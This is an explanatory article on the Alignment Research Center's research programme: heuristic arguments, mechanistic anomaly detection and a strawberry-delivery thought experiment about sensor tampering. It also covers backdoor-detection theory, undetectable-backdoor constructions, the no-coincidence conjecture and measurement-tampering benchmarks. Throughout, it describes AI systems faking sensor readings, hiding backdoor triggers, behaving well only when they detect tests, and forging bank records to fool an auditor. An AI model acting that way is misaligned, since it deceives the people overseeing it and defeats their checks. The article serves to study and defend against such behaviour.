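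To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any quantity and any collection of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They list six properties the program should have. For example, an irrelevant argument shouldn't change the guess, and neither should repeating an argument. They knew of no program with all six properties, so in 2022 ARC had good examples of heuristic arguments but no general definition.

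### Finding a glider from two sensors

ARC works through the method in the Game of Life, the grid world from its 2022 post, where each cell is alive or dead. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. After four steps in empty space, the same pattern reappears one cell to the right and one cell down.

The imaginary scientists can't see the grid and don't know its rules. Their two sensors, A and B, lie on a diagonal 25 cells apart and fire when their cells are alive. A glider takes 100 steps to travel from one to the other. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. This actually happens on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B. They call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like.

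The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings. ARC supposes that this model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs the readings at the two sensors. The scientists can examine this model, and they look for an argument that explains why it produces so many of these A-B patterns.

A first attempt treats all the cells as independent at every step. Under this assumption, the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5%, then to about 0.75%, and then quickly towards zero. This estimate is inaccurate because live cells cluster and some debris lasts forever. More importantly, it treats the two sensors as independent, so it can't explain why they fire together.

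The next attempt is to follow a chain of events. The random fill has about a 0.004% chance of containing the five cells of a glider at any one place. The path ahead of the glider is probably clear. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

| Basis for the estimate | How often B fires 100 steps after A |
|---|---|
| The sensors are independent | 0.0001% |
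| Gliders travel from A to B | 0.004% |
| The scientists' observations | 0.01% |

The glider argument accounts for only 40% of the patterns. ARC admits that this isn't very good and thinks a bit of work, such as including gliders that form after the first step, would improve it. But the argument is based on a specific mechanism, so to check whether it operated in a particular case, the scientists only have to find out whether the five cells appeared and whether anything got in their way. If one glider hit A and a different one happened to hit B at the right moment, the argument doesn't cover the pattern.

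A program could make these checks without anyone knowing what a glider is. They are easy here because the argument is a short chain of events. For heuristic arguments in general, ARC was only tentatively optimistic that one could measure how far an argument covers a particular case.

### Leaving out parts of an explanation

A complete explanation of the model's forecasts would also include the unusual ways of setting off both sensors. ARC's example is an *acorn*, another small pattern, which might appear between the sensors and set off both as it spreads. Someone could even build a machine in the Game of Life to convince the scientists that they have seen a glider. If the scientists accepted every case the explanation covered, they would accept the acorn and the machine too.

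ARC's solution is to check which parts of the explanation can be removed. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors and acorns for the other 0.01%, and the scientists insist on explaining at least 99.9%. They can delete the part about acorns and still meet this standard. The shortened explanation doesn't cover a pattern that an acorn caused, so the test flags that pattern as suspicious. The scientists can't delete the part about gliders, because the rest would explain only 0.01%. Coincidences are even easier to leave out, because they contribute nothing to the correlation, even though they produce some A-B patterns.

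ARC also describes a simple general case. Suppose a forecast can come about through *N* separate mechanisms, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that add up to *P*. An explanation may leave out any mechanisms whose combined probability is no more than *εP*, where *ε* is a small allowance that people choose. A new case that depends entirely on mechanism *k* then looks suspicious whenever

*p*ₖ ≤ *εP*.

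The allowance has to be larger than the share of tampering on the trusted data, which may be above zero even if no tampering happened, because the predictor might assign it a small probability. The allowance should also be smaller than the share of every honest mechanism, and there may be no number that satisfies both conditions. ARC imagines a billion equally common ways for objects to stay put and an allowance of one in a billion. Each way is rare enough to leave out, so the test flags a diamond that nobody has touched. ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable.

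The test has a more serious problem if people can divide an argument however they like, because every delivery is unusual in some respect. Suppose the truck carries 412 crates and leaves at 6:14 on a wet Tuesday. Someone could split "strawberries stay intact in trucks" into one argument about trips exactly like this one and another about all other trips. Hardly any trusted cases depend on the first argument, so the explanation can do without it, and the test flags the delivery. Every other delivery could be flagged the same way, which would make the test useless.

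ARC hoped that the structure of arguments would prevent this. The reason strawberries stay intact in trucks does not depend on the number of crates, so the argument should still cover a truck with 412 crates. Alternatively, people could find one explanation first and then only delete parts of it, which would stop anyone from adding irrelevant conditions. ARC thought both ideas plausible but had not shown that either works.

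### A real strawberry from an unusual plan

The test may flag some cases that are unusual but good. A *glider gun* is a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps producing gliders. These gliders are real, but the test would probably flag them because the scientists' explanation includes the way gliders normally form, by chance in the first random fill. Adding glider guns to the trusted data would solve this, but the scientists may have no examples they can trust. For instance, glider guns might appear only in worlds with advanced AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors.

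The convoy has the same problem. In the trusted data, strawberries reach plates from fields, shops and fridges, never across a battlefield behind decoy trucks, so the honest campaign would look as suspicious as the two dishonest ones. ARC recognised that its test might reject a clever new defence of the diamond just as it rejects tampering.

Rejecting everything new is sometimes acceptable. In Xu's proposal, people inspect each flagged case and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to an approved list. With a million trusted cases from a world that isn't changing, he expected false alarms in only about one case in a million. But people can't tell by inspecting the convoy's campaign whether it is harmless, which is why they wanted the test.

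Filan pressed Xu with a case in which the AI has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and says that the only way to keep it is to beat him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall. He said the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but can be in the vault for any reason. By this standard, the AI in the convoy example could use decoys, artillery or chess to get the strawberry onto Sally's plate, as long as the camera shows a strawberry because one is there.

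Xu proposed using a second sensor to separate these two parts. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and a camera and a scale both detect it. Each sensor is positive 50% of the time, so if they were independent, both would be positive 25% of the time. Instead, both are positive 50% of the time, because the same diamond sets off both.

Many earlier events, such as a robbery or a successful defence, affect whether the diamond is there. The diamond itself is the *latest common cause* of the camera and scale readings. After that, the two causal paths are separate, with light travelling to the camera and weight pressing on the scale.

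The test flags the new plan if some explanation accounts for at least 99.9% of the readings on the trusted data, and for the camera's reading and the scale's reading under the new plan when each is taken separately, but not for those two readings occurring together.

Suppose a robber appears for the first time and the AI builds a wall. Without the wall there would be no diamond, so an explanation of either reading has to include the wall. To explain the trusted data, it must already include the fact that a diamond sets off both instruments. Any explanation of one reading therefore has to explain the other too, and the plan passes.

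Now suppose the AI tampers separately with the camera and the scale, and each act of tampering explains the reading of one instrument. The two instruments hardly ever go wrong together in the trusted data, so an explanation that rules out simultaneous errors loses perhaps one part in a thousand of its accuracy there. Under the new plan, that explanation can't account for the joint reading at all, so the test flags the plan.

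Xu also gave an example with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor read positive, and the fifth does the same to the other sensor. A planner that selects the cheapest way to get two positive readings will spend $2 on the last two levers and lose the diamond. If the test rules out that plan, the cheapest one left costs $3 and builds the wall.

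Xu admitted that it sounds absurd for an explanation to include the camera being positive and the scale being positive, but not both being positive. He answered that an explanation is a limited set of mechanisms and doesn't have to include everything that follows logically from them. Whether this makes sense depends on the mathematics. ARC's best candidate was *cumulant propagation*, which follows averages, variances and correlations through a computation one step at a time. With it, an explanation might include the effect of tampering on each sensor but leave out its effect on the correlation between them. But ARC wasn't sure how generally one can speak of a correlation in a single case, and said it didn't know whether the proposal would work.

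Filan also suggested that if the AI is very good at getting what it wants, its desire for the diamond to appear safe could explain both readings at once. Tampering would then have a common cause too, and might pass the test. Xu thought an explanation would have to be more detailed, because the AI still has to do one thing to the camera and another to the scale, but he said he found this part of the problem confusing.

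### Why a strawberry's properties go together

A replica strawberry on Sally's plate is harder to catch than a false recording because it reflects light into the camera and presses on the scale, so the two readings do have a common cause. ARC therefore considers more of what people notice about strawberries, including their shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. These features occur together far more often than they would by chance, and the test involves finding out why.

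ARC imagines a predictor that combines a detailed model of physics with expectations about what the world contains at the start. To describe the world reasonably well, these expectations have to include supermarkets with objects that have all the properties of a strawberry. Objects tend to keep their properties, which lead to the observations. For example, light that reflects off the berry's pigments looks red.

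Strawberries also come from seeds. The predictor expects the world to contain seeds with the right combination of genes, which grow into plants whose berries have the right combination of properties. If the predictor covers a long enough period, the explanation also has to include later generations. Some predictors might represent a strawberry as a basic kind of object instead of a collection of atoms, and others might start their predictions before strawberries evolved. ARC thought the same reasoning would apply to them.

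A plan passes only if the predictor forecasts all the observations of a strawberry. Every explanation that accounts for 99.9999% of the correlation among those observations on the trusted data must also cover the new case. ARC used this rule to classify several objects.

| What is on the plate | Why its properties go together | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A berry that a robot picked in a field | It grew with them and kept them | A strawberry |
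| An imitation from a laboratory | Somebody made it look and taste like a strawberry | Not a strawberry |
| An atom-for-atom replica | A machine copied all of them from a strawberry | Not a strawberry |
| A berry from a plant with a synthesised genome | Somebody read a strawberry's genes and rebuilt them | Not a strawberry |
| A berry that somebody smashed and rebuilt | The repair restored them | Probably not a strawberry |

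The laboratory imitation fails for the same reason as the acorn. People sometimes make imitation strawberries, but an explanation can omit this and still account for more than 99.9999% of the correlation. The replica and the berry with the synthesised genome fail because an explanation of the trusted data doesn't need to mention copying machines or gene synthesis. This doesn't settle whether people should accept those two verdicts.

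Whether an imitation passes depends on how strict the observations are. If people counted anything that looked like a strawberry on a webcam, plastic strawberries would probably make up far more than one in a million of the trusted cases. Any explanation would then have to cover them, so the toy from Sally's kitchen would pass. If people also checked for flavour and seeds, hardly any fakes would remain among the trusted cases. A film and a weight reading from the convoy would probably not be strict enough.

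If no robot has ever picked a strawberry before, the robot's delivery is unusual in the same way as the glider gun, and its berry passes the test only if the test relies on the latest common cause. The same is true of the convoy's berry. ARC's closest example in the Game of Life is a glider that reaches B only because a machine clears debris out of its way. ARC hopes this would count as a glider. It is more likely to count if the scientists ask specifically why B fires exactly 100 steps after A, because the glider's own movement determines that interval, whatever clears the path. The convoy's army clears a path in much the same way. The reason nobody crushes the strawberry is new, but the berry keeps its colour and flavour for the same reason as any other uncrushed strawberry.

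### Can anyone find the explanations?

All of this assumes that people have an explanation of the predictor's forecasts. In the Game of Life, ARC could write one down because it knew the rules and had chosen a very simple model. A real predictor might have trillions of parameters that nobody designed. ARC wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance nobody could find the explanations, whether by ARC's plan or any other. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. If any of it did, he expected that a lot of it would.

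David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the programme. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) describes a plan to search for explanations automatically while a model is training. A formula would score each explanation, and the search would improve the score. ARC believed that an explanation, written in the right mathematical language, need not be much longer than the fact it explains. It therefore hoped that finding one would take little more computation than training the model.

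Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and those events can't be found in its parameters. Researchers explaining a model's behavior have to take some facts like this as given. But if they also take it as given that the model behaves well in tests, they will miss a model that behaves well only because it can detect the tests. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts to take as given. In a strawberry test, researchers would have to take it as given that strawberries are red, but they must not assume that the plate holds a strawberry whenever the camera shows one.

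The search could also waste time on explanations the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A scoring formula that rewards deep explanations might lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory. The search could then run out of computing time before it reached anything to do with deception.

The last difficulty Matolcsi raises concerns explanations that refer to somebody's goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. Explaining the convoy's success will probably require similar steps about drivers and soldiers. But "a competent AI wanted the camera to show a strawberry" explains an honest delivery and a faked one equally well. The same is true of an explanation that refers to the agent at the depot, who was instructed to repack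 the cargo so that it passes inspection.

In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied to these points in the comments, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about data from the outside world. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact of this kind, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favors simple facts shouldn't accept it. ARC also no longer plans to decide which facts deserve an explanation. For a network with a trillion parameters, it wants a single explanation of roughly the same size that helps answer almost any question about the network.

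This answers the worry about wasted effort better than the one about goals. The researcher agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, neither people nor the first AI will be sure what the new one will do. ARC doesn't promise to remove that uncertainty. So if the convoy's predictor can't determine whether the agent at the depot will pack the strawberry or a replica, we can't find out from an explanation of its forecast either.

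An ARC researcher who still considered the programme promising also replied, listing false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the most serious objections. The researcher thought a working theory of explanations would be useful even if this application failed.

### ARC's research in 2026

According to *ARC progress update* (2025), ARC reorganised its research around a more basic and concrete goal, which now takes up most of its time. It wants to learn about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC calls a method *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

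ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by the physicist-turned-theorist Michael Winer, illustrates this with prime factors.

Suppose someone wants to know whether numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They score each even case +1 and each odd case −1 to find the average. They check 1,000 numbers and get a total of +60. An opinion pollster would divide by 1,000 and estimate an average of 0.06. Someone using the mechanistic method would presume that the scores balance out and that the checked numbers are no evidence about the others, so they would divide by 2³⁰ and estimate about 0.00000006. By the same reasoning, a thousand honest deliveries would be no evidence that the next one will be honest, unless people also knew why the first thousand were honest.

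The approach has produced results for wide, layered networks with random parameters, where ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that significantly outperform random sampling. The method is a form of the cumulant propagation that ARC introduced in 2022. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates. These results are progress on a problem that had looked very vague, but a network with random parameters hasn't learned anything. A strawberry test needs explanations of trained networks, which are hard to explain because of their structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so a program would have to use it.

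Mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the programme. Winer calls it "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models perform well. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Researchers elsewhere have built detectors that don't use heuristic arguments. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how closely a model's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on trusted examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks.

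Christiano, who has returned to ARC as its executive director, describes its programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks the first, that everything a computation does has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives the second, that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the networks, less than a 50% chance. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

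He still believes that explanations would let people train an AI on the causes of its sensor readings, instead of on the readings alone. ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

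## Could a real and a faked strawberry be impossible to tell apart inside the AI?

If ARC found a complete explanation of the convoy's predictor, the explanation might contain one mechanism for real strawberries and another for fakes, with no efficient way to tell which one produced the forecast for a particular plan. A procedure is *efficient*, in the technical sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Slower procedures soon become useless on anything as large as a modern AI.

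Christiano raised the possibility in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) that the two could be impossible to tell apart inside a predictor. The predictor would forecast the same readings for a plan that produces a real strawberry and a plan that fakes one. In some sense it "doesn't know" which kind of plan it has been given, so it couldn't honestly report which one it was.

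### Numbers that pass for primes

Christiano's example is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. Pick a random number *a* smaller than *n*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes:

*a*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *n*).

Every prime passes the test, but most composite numbers, which are products of smaller primes, soon fail it. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime.

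But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every *a*. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. So *a*² leaves 1 modulo 3, *a*¹⁰ leaves 1 modulo 11, and *a*¹⁶ leaves 1 modulo 17. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the three primes does divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave 0 modulo that prime. So 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors rather than because it is prime. Mathematicians call composites like this *Carmichael numbers*.

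There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers, so more than 99% of the numbers that pass are prime. Someone who tried numbers at random could reasonably conclude that passing means being prime. That conclusion can mislead them when they search for a number that passes and also meets some other condition. Suppose they want a prime above 2 that is one more than a cube. There are none, because *x*³ + 1 = (*x* + 1)(*x*² − *x* + 1). But a computer that searches up to 10,000 for a passing number of this form will find exactly one, 1729, which is 12³ + 1 but isn't prime, because it equals 7 × 13 × 19.

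| In the number example | In the strawberry problem |
|---|---|
| A number | A plan |
| The number passes the Fermat test | The predictor forecasts sensor readings that show a strawberry |
| The number is prime | A real strawberry is on the plate |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan uses a fake or tampers with the sensors |
| The number must also be one more than a cube | The plan must also get past an enemy army |
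| A stronger test separates the two kinds of number | An efficient procedure separates the two mechanisms |

Stronger tests exist for numbers, so the last row is no obstacle there. The Miller-Rabin test also checks smaller powers on the way to the final one. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. So 67² also leaves 1 (4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1). If a prime divides *x*² − 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), it must divide one of the two factors, so only numbers that leave 1 or −1 have squares that leave 1. Since 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 but divides neither 66 nor 68, it must be composite.

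Christiano therefore asks us to imagine that training has found the Fermat test but can't find anything like Miller-Rabin. Mathematicians were in that position until the 1970s. He wants an automatic way to turn the weak test into a strong one, using less extra information than it takes to write down the weak test. If something similar worked for predictors, any training process powerful enough to find the predictor could probably also find the procedure for separating its mechanisms. He knew of no such method, and thought that finding one would be very hard even for primes, since it would have to reveal something about primality without using any facts about numbers.

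One reader objected that the AI misses a certain kind of tampering because it has never encountered it, a gap in its abilities that more training data would fix. Christiano answered that the AI can exploit Carmichael numbers without recognising them, by running the Fermat test on one candidate after another until something passes. A planner that tries campaign after campaign until the forecast looks good could arrive at a fake strawberry in the same way.

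### Would other methods do any better?

If no efficient procedure can separate the mechanisms, inspecting the AI differently won't help. ARC's earlier work looked for a training method that rewards the direct translator over the human simulator. In this case there may be no direct translator to reward, and gradient descent can't learn a computation that doesn't exist, however good the labels are.

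Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, has the same limit. Someone can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a number that passes is prime. Researchers might likewise understand every part of the convoy's predictor without being able to compute whether a given plan produces a real strawberry.

In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which could expose a swapped label. But if the best plans come from a predictor whose mechanisms nobody can separate, the debaters can't separate them either. People could accept only plans that the debaters can explain, but those would probably be worse. Christiano considers that a milder failure than tampering, although it could still be catastrophic if other developers didn't accept the same restriction.

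He gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The general claim could be false because of some exotic piece of mathematics even if every kind of tampering that matters is easy to recognise, so the remaining 80% isn't the chance that fake strawberries are undetectable.

Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can tell apart. He gave the lack of examples little weight because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough to search properly for counterexamples. He also knew of calculations that depend on a hidden structure without revealing it. For instance, computing a single number called a determinant can show that a group of people can be split into compatible pairs, but not who goes with whom.

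Strawberries may be an easier case than primes. Christiano notes that being prime has little interesting internal structure and is more like a raw fact. A strawberry's journey has much more structure, and a predictor that forecasts it in detail presumably has to represent the crates, trucks and depot along the way. Christiano suggests checking whether AIs have this kind of mechanical understanding, as well as making sensors harder to fool.

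### Hidden triggers

Researchers can prove more about a narrower question, which concerns backdoors. A *backdoor* is a hidden change to a model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game with four steps:

1. An attacker chooses a function *f* that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
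2. Someone draws a random input *x*\* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a second function *f*\* that gives the opposite answer on *x*\* but disagrees with *f* on at most a small share *ε* of inputs.
4. A defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can read the entire function. In the strawberry problem, *f* could be a model that correctly identifies which plans deliver a strawberry, and *f*\* could be a nearly identical model that gets one plan wrong. The defender then has a plan, the model's answer for that plan, and the model's full workings, much as people would in ARC's test.

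With unlimited computing time, the defender can usually win if *ε* is small enough. How small depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender learns a fresh function from random examples of the function they were given, then compares the two on the suspicious input. Because the trigger is rare, the fresh copy will probably lack the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If *d* is 1,000 and *ε* is one in a million, the proof limits the error rate to roughly 1.5%. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the proof guarantees nothing better than a coin toss.

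This defence can take exponential time. A fast version exists if there is an efficient way to learn functions of that class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, which can represent almost anything a computer can run in reasonable time.

The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that there is an efficient *indistinguishability obfuscator*, a program that scrambles circuits so that if two circuits behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The attacker scrambles a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer on the trigger, writes in the wrong answer, and scrambles the result.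 An efficient defender can then do little better than guess.

So, on those assumptions, no single efficient detector works on every possible model. Christiano's worry about primes goes further, because any particular backdoored circuit does have a very simple detector, which checks whether the input is *x*\*, although the defender doesn't know *x*\*. In the discussion of his 2022 post, Christiano had already granted that scrambled circuits defeat any fully general method. He thought this might not matter, because a training process able to find a scrambled circuit could find the unscrambled one just as easily.

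Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it might well produce models obfuscated in a looser sense. They point out that people who train a model can examine the whole training process. In their construction, a defender given similar help, in the form of the original key, could easily detect the trigger.

One of the paper's positive results comes closer to what ARC hopes to do with strawberries. A *decision tree* answers a question by checking one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can spot a suspicious one by how deep its leaf is. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than about a one in a billion chance of reaching a leaf 40 questions down. This check takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't require trying other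 inputs. The paper calls such a defence *mechanistic* because it relies on how the model arrived at its answer.

The same idea doesn't carry over easily to Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and" and "or". A defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that gives the wrong answer on just one input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event. A strawberry detector might similarly have to reorganise the predictor before it could find anything strange.

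The game also favours the defender because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, defence would be impossible. In the convoy, a planner searches for a plan that gets approval, so the plan that people have to judge is not random. The paper acknowledges a similar flaw in its analogy between backdoors and an AI that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. For that reason, it describes defences based on learning as unsatisfying and mechanistic ones as more promising.

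### Can people clear a model in advance?

An earlier result suggests it could be impossible to inspect the predictor once, before any plans arrive, and certify that it contains no mechanism for approving fakes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

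In one construction, the backdoor activates only for inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the company's secret key. If the bank can query the model but can't look inside, it has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The construction works for any model if secure digital signatures exist.

Other constructions stay undetectable even if the bank sees all the weights and training data. The company uses the normal training method on the normal data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For a simple neural network with one hidden layer, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected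 points that somebody has hidden in a random graph.

ARC's 2024 paper gives its defender a specific input because of these results. All of these attacks need a dishonest trainer. The ones that a full inspection of the weights can't detect work only for a few simple kinds of model, and people can block them by supplying the random numbers themselves and verifying that the company trained the model correctly. But the attacks show that someone with complete access to a model can't always tell what is in it. For the strawberry problem, this is a reason to check each plan when it arrives rather than try to clear the predictor once and for all.

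A more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows a limit on what an attacker can hide when a model learns a backdoor only from the labels on its training examples. Any procedure that installs such a backdoor also learns the rule that triggers it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

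If this extends to tampering, then people should also be able to learn a mechanism that a predictor learned from examples. But the defender needs correctly labeled examples, and Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem. In the convoy case, people don't have correct labels.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The other main theoretical development concerns whether explanations exist at all. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

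ARC turned this into a conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which never send two inputs to the same output. Take a circuit with 3*n* bits of input and output. It has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros produces an output that ends in *n* zeros. When *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none at all is roughly

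(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, and for simple reasons. A circuit that flips every bit has it because zeros at the end of the input become ones.

The conjecture says there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice as input. For every circuit with property *P*, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice acts as an explanation, and the second condition stops the program from accepting everything. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that for any yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers have short proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most complexity theorists doubt this. ARC's conjecture is much weaker, because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property.

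*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, given a plausible extra assumption. Hilton, who worked on the backdoor paper, explained that the weakened and original versions are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have property *P*. If the fraction were larger, *P* would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and he thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

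A trained network predicts far better than a random one, which ARC regards as a similar kind of surprise. If the conjecture is true, it supports the first of Christiano's two bets, that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If it is false, ARC says it might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction. But a true conjecture wouldn't show how to find the advice, and an explanation wouldn't necessarily let anyone separate two mechanisms. For example, the explanation of why 561 passes the Fermat test depends on its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

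### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and one of the assumptions of ARC's theorem about circuits fails.

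Later that month, OpenAI refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm takes time

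(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where *m* is the number of clauses in the formula. This is less than the hypothesis allowed, but it still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. ARC's theorem only assumes that no attack runs in polynomial time, so the refutation leaves it standing.

The theorem's two assumptions are also closely related. Morimae, Shirakawa and Yamakawa, in *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, note that obfuscation gives one-way functions if NP problems are hard in a suitable worst-case sense. So overturning the theorem would require showing either that obfuscation is impossible or that those problems are easier than almost everyone believes. The proof for the random Fourier features backdoors is more vulnerable, because an efficient algorithm for the relevant lattice problems would be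 enough to undermine it.

The no-coincidence conjecture appears to remain open, and even many new proofs may not settle it. ARC suspects that the conjecture is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has property *P* by chance. ARC thinks people could still find a checking program that probably works, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

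A proof that P = NP would change all this, because it would make NP equal to coNP and give people an efficient way to search for the advice. Fortnow reported in November, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the problem was still unsolved. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes that solving P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

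## How well do tampering detectors work in experiments?

The theory doesn't settle whether people can tell real strawberries from fakes by looking inside an ordinary trained model. But researchers have built rough detectors and tested them on cases where they already knew which outcomes were fake.

### Four datasets with known fakes

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments based on ARC's ideas about sensors that agree for the wrong reason. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements, which stand in for the film and the scale. In the trusted data, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted data includes examples where all the measurements are positive even though the intended outcome did not occur. The researchers knew which examples these were but withheld that information when training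 their detectors.

| Dataset | Intended outcome | Measurements | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a list inside a short program | The vault's highest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | Programs whose actions can't fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Stories in very simple English, without tampering |
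| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether a rewritten version contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Texts with no other instructions that imitate these features |
| Function correctness | A piece of code does its job | The results of its tests | Functions of four lines or fewer |

In one example of tampering from the vault, a robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the contents. In one story, the AI copies the bank's website, tricks the auditor into using the copy and forges a network of transactions. In other stories, the AI really earns the money, but by hacking or identity theft, which sounds like tampering. These stories resemble the honest convoy that used decoys and false logs.

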